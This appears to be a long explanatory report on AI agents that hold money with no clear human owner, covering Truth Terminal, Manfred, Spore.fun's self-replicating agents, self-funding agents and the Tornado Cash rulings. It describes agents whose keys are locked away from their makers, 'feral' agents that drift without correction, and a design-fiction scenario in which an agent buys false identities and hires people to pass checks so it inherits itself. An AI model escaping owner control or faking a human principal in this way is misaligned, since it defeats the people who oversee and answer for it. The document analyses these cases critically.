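The proof of lockout depends on the TEE keeping its secrets even from someone with physical access to the machine. In 2025, researchers published laboratory attacks that used physical access to defeat the protections of several widely used TEEs, including the Intel type that TEE_HEE had used. The attacks could also produce false attestations that passed the standard checks.

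Flashbots replied that the attacks did not affect its products because it allowed operators to run its system only in approved cloud data centres. It also pointed out that the designers had never intended these protections to withstand physical attack. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a review by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, identifies the underlying gap in attestation, which shows what software is running but not, by itself, who has custody of the machine. The engineer found that every network that published a response either already restricted who could operate its machines or began to do so.

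An attestation alone is therefore weak evidence that a launcher has locked himself out. A dishonest launcher with the machine in his own home might keep secret access while telling depositors that he had none. If the agent harmed someone, he could use the attestation to deny responsibility. Nothing suggests that TEE_HEE's makers kept secret access, and researchers published the attacks about a year after the launch.

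The current remedy is to keep the machine in a guarded data centre and have the operator, or a trusted witness, confirm that it is there, which can give depositors more confidence in the lock. But the data centre belongs to an identifiable company that can switch the machine off, and a court can order the company to do so. Flashbots and others are working on chips that would protect their secrets even from someone who physically possesses the chip. The Ritual engineer thinks such hardware is years away.

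## Truth Terminal and Manfred: two agents said to own property

In October 2024, the month TEE_HEE's makers locked themselves out of its accounts, another AI agent on X, Truth Terminal, became known as the first AI millionaire. Truth Terminal had no such lock, and its creator, Andy Ayrey, who had started it as an art project, managed its wallet himself. In 2026, a small software business in Ohio announced that its agent, Manfred, had founded a company and opened a bank account in the company's name. Headlines presented both agents as property owners. Truth Terminal's story is fairly easy to check because Ayrey has spoken publicly about his role at length, but Manfred's depends mostly on its builders' word.

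### How Truth Terminal came into money

Truth Terminal grew out of Infinite Backrooms, a project in which Ayrey had two copies of Claude 3 Opus, a language model made by Anthropic, talk to each other with no human taking part. The conversations drifted to an obscene internet image from the 1990s, and a mock religion grew up around it. Agnew writes in the introduction to *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, an interview, that Ayrey then trained Llama 70B, an open model, further on about 500 megabytes of text. He gave the new model an account on X on 17 June 2024, according to the timeline in Blockworks' *Preaching the Goatse gospel* (2024).

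In July, Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, began a public exchange with the account about buying it. The account's replies rejected a sale, so Andreessen offered a grant and asked what the bot needed. International Business Times' *Permissionless Funding* reports that the bot requested its own processor, $10,000 to $15,000 for further training, and $20,000 to $30,000 for financial security. Andreessen sent $50,000 in bitcoin.

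MDZ's *Un meme, una inteligencia artificial millonaria y la nueva religión de internet*, an Argentine news article from June 2026, says that Truth Terminal made up a bitcoin address when Andreessen asked for one. Any money he sent there would have been lost. Ayrey created a real wallet, gave the program access to it and corrected the post. The first payment out was $1,000 to Ayrey, for connecting the program to an image generator. MDZ was writing two years after the event, but if its account is right, Ayrey made the wallet's key and could have kept a copy, so he was paying himself from a wallet that he could also have emptied.

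On 10 October, an anonymous developer used Pump.fun, a website where anyone can create a coin, to launch a cryptocurrency named Goatseus Maximus, or GOAT, after the mock religion. Truth Terminal's account endorsed GOAT, the price soared, and a story spread that an AI had created the coin with Andreessen's money. Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* (2024) corrected this story, reporting Ayrey's admission that neither he nor the bot had created GOAT. Horowitz and Andreessen's *Truth Terminal* (2024) also credits an anonymous developer, although it describes Truth Terminal as an autonomous chatbot.

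### What the wallet was worth

GOAT reached its highest price, $1.36, on 17 November 2024, according to CoinMarketCap's *Goatseus Maximus price*. With almost a billion tokens in existence, the whole coin was then worth about $1.36 billion on paper. Blockworks' *GOAT is no longer Truth Terminal's largest holding* reports that people had given Truth Terminal's wallet nearly two million GOAT, a small share that would have been worth at most $2.7 million at the peak.

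The larger sums came from other coins. Their creators sent some to the wallet, hoping the account would mention them, and the wallet soon held hundreds of different tokens. After one of them, Fartcoin, rose sharply in price, CoinGape's *Truth Terminal's Fartcoin Soars 62,400%, Hits $25M Holdings* valued the wallet's Fartcoin at $25 million. In January 2025, CryptoRank, a crypto data site, put the whole portfolio at $43 million. MDZ gives a peak of $66 million but doesn't explain how it got that figure.

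Nobody could have sold the tokens for those sums. A paper value is the latest price multiplied by the number of tokens held, and that price may come from a small trade. The Fartcoin holding made up almost 3% of the value of all Fartcoin, so selling it quickly would have pushed the price down. CryptoRank noted that selling the holdings in many of the smaller coins would have wiped out those coins' value.

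By August 2026, CoinGecko's *Goatseus Maximus* put the value of all GOAT at about $14 million, 99% below the peak. Two million GOAT would then have been worth roughly $28,000, less than Andreessen's original gift. The whole wallet has no reliable current valuation, because it received hundreds of coins that few people want to buy, and its managers have since sold some holdings and added to others.

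### Who chose the posts

Ayrey says that the model wrote every post but that he decided which ones appeared. In July 2024, he said that he filtered them "to check for isms and infohazards", meaning bigotry and dangerous information. He described a more active role to Agnew, saying that he selects among the many ways the model can continue a text and works his way towards the novel ones. If he chose among ten continuations at each of five steps, he would be picking one text out of 100,000. He could therefore strongly influence what the account posted without typing a word.

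Blockworks guessed that Ayrey had nudged the account towards Andreessen, since hundreds of other people had been promoting their tokens to it. ChainCatcher reported that he denied putting information into the model's prompts. Outsiders cannot settle the question, because Truth Terminal had nothing like TEE_HEE's attestation.

Ayrey also had a financial interest in the posts he approved, because he owned some of the GOAT they praised. He disclosed holding 1.25 million tokens, which other people had given him. He said that he had not traded since the excitement began and would not sell before publishing his plans for the project. At the November peak, those tokens would have been worth about $1.7 million on paper. Protos pointed out that he had legal duties concerning investment promotion and truth in advertising. A court would be unlikely to excuse him from them just because a model had drafted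 the advertisement.

### From one man's wallet to a foundation

In the same disclosure, Ayrey said that he managed the wallet and would move it to a legal entity, "trust or similar", designed to meet the bot's needs. MDZ reports that the program never had access to the wallet that held the GOAT, unlike the earlier bitcoin wallet. CryptoRank's claim that all AI agents have human-controlled wallets was too broad, given TEE_HEE, but it was correct for Truth Terminal.

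On 27 November 2024, Ayrey announced that he was moving the money to a "globally distributed multisig", as CoinGape's *GOAT Price At Risk?* reported. A multisig is a wallet that releases funds only when several key holders sign. This should have prevented Ayrey from spending the money alone, though it gave the program no new power. He also promised that nobody would trade until the project had published rules for the wallet.

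In January 2025, Ayrey set up a foundation to hold the wallet and the project's intellectual property. ChainCatcher reports that he and a finance committee then discussed how to sell some of the Fartcoin without disrupting the market. They accepted a private offer from an anonymous buyer, who agreed not to resell in a way that would move the price. The sale was completed on 21 January. They spent part of the proceeds on more GOAT, a coin Ayrey had earlier disclosed owning, so he could have gained from the purchase even if he kept his promise not to sell. People made each of these decisions, and Truth Terminal made none of the trades.

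Ayrey described the foundation as a short-term solution. *Truth Terminal Foundation Brings Independent AI to Crypto* (Pandey, 2025) reports that his goal for 2025 was to make Truth Terminal a "sovereign, independent entity". In June 2026, MDZ reported that a nonprofit, Truth Collective, was still administering the assets. Orb's blockchain explorer page, *TruthTerminal Truth Collective Multisig Transaction History*, labels the address Ayrey published in November 2024 as Truth Collective's.

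MDZ blames the law and calls the bot a legal prisoner, but the law isn't the only obstacle. The key holders could generate a key inside a sealed program, as TEE_HEE's makers did, and send everything to it. That would give the money to a model that, by MDZ's own account, invented a bitcoin address the first time someone offered to pay it, so keeping the keys looks like good judgement regardless of the law.

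### Who owned Truth Terminal's money

A chatbot cannot legally accept a gift, so Andreessen's bitcoin must have gone to a person. Protos reports that Andreessen knew he was giving it to Ayrey. Ownership of the tokens sent by strangers is less clear, since many senders presumably thought of the bot as the recipient, but Ayrey held the key and nobody else had a better claim. The trust Ayrey first proposed would not have made the bot an owner either. A trustee would have owned the assets and had to use them for a stated purpose. American law already allows such trusts for the care of pets, which cannot own anything.

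The foundation became the owner when it took over. The multisig's key holders control the money, and whoever runs the model controls the agent. In October 2024, that was Ayrey, who changed its code and could end it at any moment. It is less clear who benefits. The foundation can hire staff, make grants and buy processors, so some of the money reaches people who work for it. But if it sticks to its stated purpose of supporting Truth Terminal, no person has a right to what is left over. Truth Terminal therefore has a legal owner and humans who can stop it, but perhaps no human beneficiary. The headlines ignored this possible lack of a beneficiary, which is the closest Truth Terminal comes to being ownerless.

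### Manfred's company

ClawBank develops software that lets AI agents use banks and other business services. Justice Conder built ClawBank through his company, Fraction Software LLC, of Kent, Ohio. On 1 May 2026, ClawBank announced that an AI agent called Manfred had registered an Ohio company, Aineko LLC, and obtained a tax number for it without direct instruction. It said that Manfred had also opened an insured bank account and set up a crypto wallet, and that the agent planned to start trading by the end of the month.

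Conder claimed that, to the company's knowledge, no AI agent had previously "autonomously initiated and completed the legal formation of its own corporation". He calls the result a "zero-human company". An LLC is not a corporation, but the claim that the agent "initiated" the formation matters more. ClawBank makes tools that agents can use to get company services, and its announcement also advertised them. An agent with such tools and instructions to act like an independent businessman may well form a company without being specifically told to, but it would still be far from acting for itself.

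The agent posts on X as Manfred Macx, the hero of Charles Stross's 2005 novel *Accelerando*. Griffin (2026), in *ClawBank AI Manfred forms its own US corporation and gets bank account*, notes that the agent's picture shows Max Headroom. This 1980s television presenter was supposedly computer-generated but was played by an actor in heavy make-up.

The press mostly repeated what ClawBank said, though Gadget Review's *AI Agent Files Its Own Company Papers and Opened a Crypto Wallet* used "purportedly" and "allegedly". The date is slightly uncertain, because Griffin's article is dated 12 April, almost three weeks before the announcement. The fullest discussion is BlockEden.xyz's *Manfred Has an EIN* (2026), from a firm that sells blockchain services and expects agents to become customers. The article says that no human signed the founding documents, but then gives good reasons to think a human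 may be behind the company.

Official and private records could test each of ClawBank's claims, though most of them are not open to the public:

| What ClawBank said Manfred did | Record that could confirm it | What the record would not prove |
|---|---|---|
| Formed an Ohio LLC | The company's filing with the state | Whether software or a person filled in the form |
| Obtained a tax number | The application, which the tax agency keeps confidential | Whether the person named on it runs the company |
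| Opened a bank account | The bank's private customer file | Whether the agent can move money without approval |
| Set up a crypto wallet | The blockchain, if ClawBank publishes the address | Who else has a copy of the private key |
| Did all this on its own initiative | Full logs of its instructions and actions | Whether anyone edited the logs |

The Ohio filing could name someone other than the owner. State of Ohio's *Form 533A* (2019), an earlier version of the form, lets an authorised member, manager or representative sign. The company must also appoint a registered agent, called a statutory agent in Ohio. BizReport's *How To File The Articles Of Organization In Ohio*, a guide from March 2026, says this agent needs a street address in the state, not a post office box. Manfred has no street address, so a person or another company presumably took on that role. A program cannot legally be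 a member or an authorised representative, so even if BlockEden.xyz is right that no human typed a signature, any name the program typed would have been somebody else's or would have had no legal effect.

### The human on the tax form

The tax number is the weakest evidence that a company has no humans. US businesses use an Employer Identification Number (EIN) to file taxes and, usually, to open a bank account. They apply for one from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, on Form SS-4. BlockEden.xyz explains that the form requires a "responsible party", who must be a human being with their own taxpayer number. This is the individual with ultimate effective control over the company, and the IRS will not knowingly issue an EIN without one.

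If the application named Conder or another person who controls the company, it was truthful and the company has a human in charge. If it named someone without control or gave false details, Manfred may be more independent, but the company got its number by misleading the IRS. Either way, ClawBank's announcement is not evidence of a lawful company with no human in charge.

BlockEden.xyz thinks the case forces the IRS either to refuse such numbers or to accept the person who deployed an agent in place of the person who controls it. The IRS faces that choice only if they are different people. Conder's company built ClawBank, and ClawBank has not claimed that anyone gave up the ability to control Manfred. If Conder can switch it off or change its instructions, he can be the responsible party in the ordinary way, even if the agent fills in the forms.

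The rule would do less to stop a founder who wanted to leave, because it works at the moment of application and depends on honest answers. ClawBank said it received the number within seconds, too quickly for an official to investigate who ran the company. A founder could truthfully name himself, obtain the number, and later withdraw from the company, as Bayern suggests. The IRS requires companies to report a new responsible party within 60 days, but after the founder left, the company would have no new person to report and nobody inside it to send the form, and the number would remain in use.

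The bank's identity check is stricter. According to BlockEden.xyz, it covers the name, date of birth, address and government document of the people behind the account. Manfred has none of these. It is far more likely that the bank accepted a human's documents than that it made an unexplained exception. That person and the bank would normally both be able to close the account.

Meow's *AI Agents Can Now Form Your Company* advertises nearly the same service in plainer terms. A customer's agent completes the company papers, the tax application and the bank's forms, while the customer stays "in control of the money". Manfred may have done no more than this, except that it is said to have acted unprompted. ClawBank said that ownership and tax rules still apply where required, which is odd if the company has no owner.

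### Who is behind Manfred

ClawBank's announcement does not make clear who the member of Aineko LLC is, but it cannot be Manfred. The obvious candidates are Conder and Fraction Software, judging by who built the agent, and nothing shows that Aineko is a zero-member LLC. The phrase "its own company" is also misleading because Aineko may not own Manfred's code. In Bayern's construction, the founder transfers the program to the company, and ClawBank has not said that anyone did this. Without a transfer, the code still belongs to its previous owner, probably Fraction Software.

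The people who run Manfred's software can stop it. They may also control its crypto wallet. If they have a copy of the private key, they can move the money whatever Manfred does. ClawBank has not published evidence that the key is kept in sealed hardware.

The beneficiary is probably the member, because an LLC's profits belong to its members unless the operating agreement says otherwise. By default, US tax law ignores an LLC with a single member and treats its income as the member's own, although BlockEden.xyz expected the company to file a partnership or small-corporation return. If Manfred makes money from trading, its human owner will owe tax on the profit, even if he never receives any of it.

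## Spore.fun and abandoned agents that can pay their own way

Truth Terminal and Manfred both seem to have people behind them who can move the money. An agent with nobody behind it would have to earn enough to pay for its own computing. Marvin Tong and his colleagues at Phala, the company whose software TEE_HEE ran on, tried to build such agents. They launched their project, Spore.fun, on 25 December 2024 and billed it as a "Hunger Games for AI agents". Each agent ran in a TEE, had its own crypto wallet and X account, and issued a cryptocurrency to raise money. It paid for its computing from the proceeds and, if the coin did well enough, created other agents.

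### How Spore.fun worked

Hu and Rong (2025), in *Spore in the Wild*, describe a design with four steps:

1. A new agent issued a coin on Pump.fun, set up its X login inside the TEE, and began advertising the coin.
2. It rented computing from Phala's network and paid with money from the coin.
3. If the coin's total paper value reached $500,000, the agent could create successors. It copied its file of settings, changed some of them at random, such as how often to post, and started new agents with their own wallets and coins.
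4. If the coin missed that target within a set time, such as 14 days, the agent had to shut itself down. Any money it had left went into a common treasury.

An agent's survival depended on the coin's price, though Phala describes this as survival by profitability. Traders can push up a price without the agent selling anything or doing useful work. The agents' income depended on speculation and could vanish when traders lost interest.

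### What happened to the agents

Hu and Rong followed the project from January to April 2025. They collected 17,214 posts by the original agent, of which all but 946 were replies to other accounts. They also traced the agents' coins on the blockchain and interviewed two of the developers for an hour each. By their count, the original agent had two successors, Adam and Eve, followed by generations of six, four and one, for a total of fourteen agents including the original. By 18 May 2025, only the original was still running. Its wallet held $114,072, and its coin had a paper value of $1.1 million.

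These figures are not fully independent of the project. Hu and Rong cite a fan-written wiki for the number of successors, and they thank Phala's staff for supplying data.

Snipers, the traders and bots that rush to buy new coins, were the main danger to new agents. Pump.fun raises a coin's price as people buy it, so the earliest buyers pay least. Anyone could see the wallets that would pay for a successor's launch, and snipers bought up the cheap coins the moment they appeared. Ordinary buyers then had little reason to join, which left the new agent short of money. Hu and Rong write that snipers wiped out Generation 1, but the original agent survived, so they may mean the first attempt to launch successors.

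The developers first tried to defend against snipers by having the agent launch seven coins and keep the one snipers had bought least, but ordinary users who had bought the others felt cheated. They then had it launch coins one at a time, drop any that attracted suspicious buying, and announce only a coin whose early buyers looked genuine. Hu and Rong compare this to an evolutionary arms race, but the developers did the adapting on the agents' side. Hu and Rong acknowledge that such help makes it doubtful whether the agents were really evolving in the wild.

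They found that Adam and Eve diverged despite starting with identical code. After about two weeks, a developer proposed letting people contribute traits to the next generation. Adam posted that it wanted "no human-interaction features" in its successors, while Eve welcomed the idea. Tong then turned these responses into rules for each agent's successors. Adam's would launch coins without protection from snipers, and most would probably fail. Eve's would accept proposals from people, limit how much each person could put in, and pay part of their profits to the agent that created them.

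Hu and Rong attribute the split to what each agent had stored in memory from its exchanges on X, and they caution that it doesn't show intent. The split is weak evidence even for an effect of memory, because language models choose their words partly at random, so two agents with identical memories might also have given different answers.

According to *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025), people who held an agent's coin also voted on the characteristics of its successors, although the project's founding rule was that only AI could create AI. Trolls found they could repeat an insult until it filled an agent's memory and the agent began using it.

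According to Hu and Rong, the developers also had a "kill switch" that could terminate any agent. But in *Sovereign Agents* (2026), Hu and Rong wrote that even the people who deploy such agents cannot terminate them on their own. The earlier statement deserves more weight because it comes from the study in which they interviewed the developers. X also had some leverage over the agents, because it required users of its developer tools to keep a verified phone number on file.

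Spore.fun's agents therefore had a controller, and in that sense they were not ownerless. They probably had a beneficiary as well, since Phala's network earned income from their computing bills. Some traders also made money, and others presumably lost it. Hu and Rong leave open who would have to compensate those traders if a successor's successor cheated them.

### What later agents earned

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, set out the condition for an agent to support itself. Over a given period, it must expect:

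revenue ≥ inference + tools + servers + transaction fees + failed attempts

Inference means running the language model. Qu and colleagues see limited evidence that agents can meet this condition for long, and most of the crypto agents they examined depended on issuing coins. They cite a 2025 test in which even leading agents successfully completed only about 2.5% of freelance projects. Newer models may do better. Qu and colleagues also cite two more encouraging claims. The AI company MiniMax reports that one of its models can run for about $1 an hour, and a developer wrote on LinkedIn that his agent had earned about $200 in a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts.

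In February 2026, the developer Sigil Wen was promoting software meant to let anyone launch a self-funding agent. Conway Research's *Automaton* creates its own wallet. It switches to a cheaper model when money runs low, cuts its activity to a minimum when money is nearly gone, and stops when its balance reaches zero. It can also pay to start copies of itself. Its creator can inspect every change it makes to its own code and can send it more money.

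In an interview summarized in TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), Wen claimed that thousands of these agents were running. He said that he was loading server credits $1,000 at a time, that the agents used them up within minutes, and that he had maxed out his own credit cards. He was vague about which agents made money, saying that successful traders keep their methods secret. He based his count on the agents' repeated checks for software updates. Those checks show that the agents were running, but his credit card bills suggest that many were not covering their own costs.

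Fortune Cat, an agent in the same system, describes its more than 230 hours of operation in *Surviving as an AI Agent*, published by Tiphis. It had $7.61 in credits left and had started 371 helper agents, all of which had stopped. The post lists writing articles for tips as the agent's main source of income but doesn't give the amount earned.

The clearest accounts come from another agent, which blogs as samiopenlife. *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned* reports that it ran on $30 a day and earned its $50 from one client, who paid for a bot in the second week. Two publishing sites then banned or suspended the agent, a third limited its posting, one marketplace for AI agents rejected all its bids, and another brought no work. In a second post, *The paper got rejected here is what it cost*, the agent acknowledges that someone else pays for its computing.

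Nobody appears to have checked these accounts. The total cost is exactly 79 times $30, so it may be the agent's allowance rather than a measured bill. The agent asks readers to buy its essays, which gives it a reason to emphasise how little money it has. Still, it had little reason to invent such a poor sales record, and its difficulties are plausible. Access to customers seems to have limited it at least as much as the quality of its work.

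Researchers have made more progress on charging agents to run than on helping them earn money. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) presents an agent on a public blockchain that automatically pays a fee for every cycle of operation and cannot continue if its account falls below a minimum. The version that would also earn enough to cover its fees does not exist yet. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that even a profitable agent with its own wallet could depend on whoever runs its server.

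### How an agent loses its owner

None of these agents is known to have lost its owner, and samiopenlife would stop if its funder stopped paying. An agent that covered its own costs would keep running even if everyone had forgotten it, so abandonment could leave it ownerless without anyone deciding that it should be. If the owner dies, the heirs may not know that the agent exists. An owner who loses the key still has legal title but may see the agent trading and be unable to stop it. If the owner belongs to a decentralised organisation that falls apart, the members keep their votes, but too few of them take part to reach a decision.

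The wallet keeps making payments in every case. Most agents would still stop fairly soon, because their owners pay the bills with bank cards that will eventually expire. The agents that could last have their own money and a hosting firm that accepts crypto. Hu and colleagues note that a company offering a model over the internet can also halt an agent by banning its account or withdrawing the model. An agent that runs a freely downloadable model avoids that risk.

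An abandoned agent may keep paying its owner. Qu and colleagues describe an arrangement in which each agent keeps enough money to operate and sends a share of the surplus to its developer's wallet. If the developer dies and nobody has the key to that wallet, the payments pile up there and no human receives them, although the agent still has a beneficiary on paper.

### A budget for an abandoned agent

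Suppose a man dies on 1 January 2027, leaving an agent with $5,000 in stablecoins that nobody else can control. The number of days the agent lasts is $5,000 divided by its daily loss. The table combines two inference costs, samiopenlife's $30 a day and MiniMax's $1 an hour, with two incomes, samiopenlife's $50 in 79 days and the blogging agent's $200 a week. Monthly figures are for 30 days.

| Monthly income | Monthly inference cost | Monthly change in reserves | Date the agent stops |
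|---|---|---|---|
| $19 | $900 | −$881 | 20 June 2027 |
| $19 | $720 | −$701 | 2 August 2027 |
| $857 | $900 | −$43 | Summer 2036 |
| $857 | $720 | +$137 | None while income and costs hold |

The last two rows are optimistic, since they assume that one good week would repeat for years. All four rows leave out the cost of servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. Adding $5 a day for those would turn the profit in the last row into a small loss, but the $5,000 would still keep the agent running for about 32 years.

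An abandoned agent can also last longer by running less often. At $1 an hour, an agent that ran for one hour a day could run on $5,000 for almost 14 years with no income. A large reserve can do as much as a good business to keep an agent running. Spore.fun's original agent could have run around the clock for 13 years at the same hourly price if it had been able to spend its $114,072 at full value.

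A blockchain agent that has run out of money can restart when someone adds funds to its wallet. The computers that maintain the blockchain charge a fee to run a program. If the program can't pay, they don't run it, but they all keep their copies of it. Hu and Fangting therefore describe such an agent as bankrupt rather than dead.

That is truer of simple programs than of today's AI agents. Large language models are too big to run on an ordinary blockchain, so an agent usually keeps its money there and runs its model on a rented machine. If the rental ends and nobody has saved the agent's software, memory and key, sending money to its wallet will not revive it. Somebody would have to save those files, or the agent would have to arrange to store them before its money ran out.

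### Feral agents and a fictional inheritance rule

Hu and Fangting expect the behaviour of a "feral" agent, one that has lost its principal, to drift as it accumulates memories, changes its own code and receives new models. If no owner corrected the agent, market pressure would reinforce whatever habits kept it solvent, including harmful ones. Their evidence of drift in real agents comes from Spore.fun, but the split between Adam and Eve there supports the claim only weakly. An abandoned agent with fixed software might instead become outdated and fail.

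They then imagine a rule to prevent abandonment. This part of their work is design fiction. They wrote a mock technical standard for Ethereum, ERC-42424, and dated it 20 February 2035. It would require every agent on the blockchain to have a human owner and a named heir. No such requirement exists. To test the idea, they played rule-makers against attackers in six stages:

1. **The starting point.** A person launches an agent that pays its own bills and sends home the surplus. Ownership means nothing more than holding the key.
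2. **The attackers wait.** The owner dies, and the agent carries on.
3. **The rule-makers require an heir.** An official record of deaths tells the blockchain that the owner has died, and the heir can claim the agent. If no heir does, verified humans vote on a new owner. If too few vote, the agent passes to a commonly governed pool.
4. **The attackers exploit the record of deaths.** They bribe witnesses to declare a living owner dead and take her agents, or they hide a real death so that her agents keep working for whoever has the keys. Worst of all, somebody could murder an owner to trigger the transfer.
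5. **The rule-makers add safeguards.** Several independent witnesses must put up money that they lose if they lie. An owner wrongly declared dead has time to object, and identity checks become stricter.
6. **The agent invents a human.** It buys identity credentials on the black market, hires people to pass the biometric checks, and names a wallet of its own as heir. When the owner dies, the agent inherits itself, and the register shows a verified human owner who does not exist.

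Hu and Fangting conclude that the contest never settles, because stricter checks make a false identity more valuable. But a rule can be useful even if some agents can evade it. An agent would reach stage 6 only if it had money, could plan and had a reason to evade the rule, and most abandoned agents would probably be continuing their old work. A named heir would solve much of the problem for those agents. The police could also question the people hired to pass the checks as witnesses.

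A more basic weakness is that the rule binds only agents whose launchers adopt it. Hu and Fangting acknowledge that anyone can put a program on an open blockchain without following the standard. They build partly on an existing Ethereum proposal, ERC-7878, which lets people write a will for their digital tokens. An owner who wants his family to be able to stop his agent can already do so more simply by leaving a copy of the key with a lawyer. That won't work if he has locked the key inside a TEE, because he can't copy it from there.

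## Tornado Cash and Ooki DAO: two US courts on software without an owner

A launcher who locks an agent's key in a TEE gives up a power he cannot get back. The developers of Tornado Cash, a program for hiding the origin of crypto payments, gave up control in much the same way in 2020. US courts have since considered what the law can do about Tornado Cash and about Ooki DAO, an online group that took over a trading program from the company that built it. Neither case involved AI, but both tested what happens when the authorities object to software that is already running and nobody claims to be in charge of it.

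### How Tornado Cash works

Because Ethereum's ledger is public, anyone who works out whose wallet an address belongs to can see everything that wallet has sent and received. Tornado Cash hides the trail by mixing many people's money in pools, which are smart contracts, programs stored on the blockchain that run when somebody sends them a transaction. A pool works in three steps:

1. A user sends a fixed sum, such as 100 ether, to the pool and receives a secret password.
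2. Other users pay the same sum into the same pool.
3. The first user presents the password, and the program pays 100 ether to a new wallet that has no visible link to the old one.

Money is very hard to trace through the pool because thousands of people use it, whereas the trail would be obvious if only one person did. No human handles the money at any point.

People used Tornado Cash for both good and bad reasons. One user donated to Ukraine through it because he feared that Russian hackers would trace the gift to him. The US Treasury said that the Lazarus Group, which works for the North Korean government, had used it to launder more than $455 million of the money it had stolen, according to Fidelity's *US scraps sanctions on Tornado Cash*, a Reuters report.

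In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, Judge Don Willett (2024) describes how Tornado Cash's developers gave up control of the software. Roman Storm, Alexey Pertsev, Roman Semenov and others uploaded the programs in 2019 and could at first update the pools. In 2020 they held a "trusted setup ceremony" with more than 1,100 participants and made at least twenty contracts permanently unchangeable. After that, nobody could alter the pools, remove them or block a user.

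People still ran other parts of the system. The developers created a DAO, whose voters could start new projects and change some optional features, though not the pools. One optional feature let users withdraw money through middlemen called relayers. A new wallet needs ether to pay Ethereum's transaction fee for a withdrawal, but sending ether to that wallet could reveal its owner. The relayer pays the fee instead and deducts it, plus a charge, from the money withdrawn. A separate contract, which could be changed, kept a register of relayers and passed part of their charges to DAO members who had locked up their voting tokens.

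### Why the Fifth Circuit found nothing to own

In August 2022 the Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, added Tornado Cash to its list of people and organisations that Americans may not deal with. It relied mainly on a 1977 statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the president block "property" in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. Six users sued, funded by the crypto exchange Coinbase. A federal judge in Texas ruled for the Treasury, holding that Tornado Cash was an entity run by its DAO, that its smart contracts were property, and that the DAO had an interest in them because it profited from the service.

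On 26 November 2024 three judges of the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, reversed that decision. Judge Willett, writing for all three, began with dictionaries from around 1977, which define property as something a person can own. He reasoned that an owner must have at least some control over a thing, and that the right to exclude others is one of the most important parts of ownership. As evidence that nobody could exclude anyone from the pools, he noted that they kept running after OFAC listed them and that North Korean hackers could still withdraw their money.

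The Treasury's fallback argument was that its regulations define property to include contracts and services "of any nature whatsoever". Willett answered that everything else on OFAC's list, from bank deposits to ships, can be owned, so the contracts and services it covers must be ownable too. He also said the pools were neither contracts nor services.

A contract needs at least two parties, and a user who pays into a pool has nobody on the other side to accept an offer or make a counteroffer. The Texas judge had compared the pools to a vending machine, which is a standing offer to anyone with a coin. Willett replied that a vending machine has an owner who can restock it, move it or unplug it. He also adopted a dictionary definition of services that requires human effort, and found no such effort in code that runs only when a user prompts it. He thought the pools were closer to a tool that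 someone uses to provide a service.

Willett also rejected the claim that Tornado Cash profited from the pools. The relayers' fees passed through the register, which people could change, and the Treasury had no evidence that any foreign national had locked up tokens to collect a share.

The weakest step in this reasoning is the inference that nobody owns what nobody can control. People own plenty of things they cannot control, such as a ring at the bottom of a lake or the money in a wallet whose key is lost. The argument is stronger because the developers gave up the pools deliberately, and an owner can abandon property. But whoever finds an abandoned bicycle can usually take it and become its owner, whereas nobody can ever take possession of the pools. The ruling makes most sense if it covers only things that are permanently beyond everyone's control, which includes very little software.

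Willett did not decide whether Tornado Cash was an entity or whether it had an interest in the pools. He accepted that people could own some changeable contracts, because the developers could disconnect them. He also acknowledged the harm that uncontrollable technology can do, but said that updating the statute was up to Congress.

### How the Treasury backed down

The Treasury lifted the sanctions rather than appeal, according to Venable's *A Legal Whirlwind Settles* (2025). In the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Notice* (2025), government lawyers told the Texas court that the Treasury had taken Tornado Cash off the sanctions list on 21 March. The Treasury cited the "novel legal and policy issues" that such sanctions raise, according to Steptoe's *Treasury Department Delists Tornado Cash Following the Fifth Circuit's Decision*, and presented the removal as its own choice. It had earlier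 argued that it was unsettled whether Tornado Cash was an entity and whether the changeable contracts were property, according to the DeFi Education Fund, an advocacy group that opposed the sanctions.

The Treasury then asked the Texas judge to treat the case as moot. The users objected, DL News reported, and with good reason, because a dismissal might have left the Treasury free to reimpose the sanctions. In April 2025 the judge permanently barred the Treasury from enforcing them (Keely 2025, *Feds Barred From Reviving 'Unlawful' Tornado Cash Sanctions*). In July the government and Coin Center, a crypto think tank, ended a parallel case in the Eleventh Circuit (Keely 2025, *Crypto Group, Treasury Drop 11th Circ. Tornado Cash Case*). The Fifth Circuit's reading therefore stands, but courts outside that circuit don't have to follow it.

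The Tornado Cash ruling also gives developers who worry about sanctions a reason to publish software that nobody can repair. Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* notes that upgradable contracts may fall within OFAC's power, yet some legislation requires DAOs to use them.

### The case against Roman Storm

The developers got much less protection. According to Reed Smith's *The Fifth Circuit limits OFAC's ability to sanction crypto transactions*, the ruling left prosecutors largely free to pursue the people involved. The government had charged Storm before the ruling. The jury's verdict form in *United States of America v. Roman Storm* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025) listed three conspiracies: to launder money, to operate an unlicensed money transmitting business, and to violate the same 1977 statute that the Fifth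 Circuit had interpreted.

In August 2025 the jury convicted Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed business but could not agree on the other two charges. Prosecutors asked to retry him on both, starting in October 2026. Storm asked Judge Katherine Polk Failla to acquit him, arguing that the evidence was legally insufficient. She heard arguments in April 2026 but signalled that she might not decide soon, according to The Defiant's *Tornado Cash Developer Roman Storm Awaits Judge's Ruling on Acquittal Bid*.

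Part of that argument concerned the user interface, the web page through which people could reach the pools. Protos' *Judge can't decide if Roman Storm should be acquitted* reported that the head of the DeFi Education Fund, who attended, accused the government of misrepresenting how the interface functions. The interface matters because the developers had given up control of the pools but could still work on the software around them. The more a conviction rests on that continuing work, the less we can infer from it about a developer who stops working on the software entirely.

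On 25 August 2026 Failla moved the retrial to 26 April 2027, with Storm's acquittal motion still undecided, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026). His conviction carries up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000. The DeFi Education Fund says that Failla must sentence him whatever happens on the other two counts, which assumes the conviction survives his motion.

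### Ooki DAO: a lawsuit through a chat box

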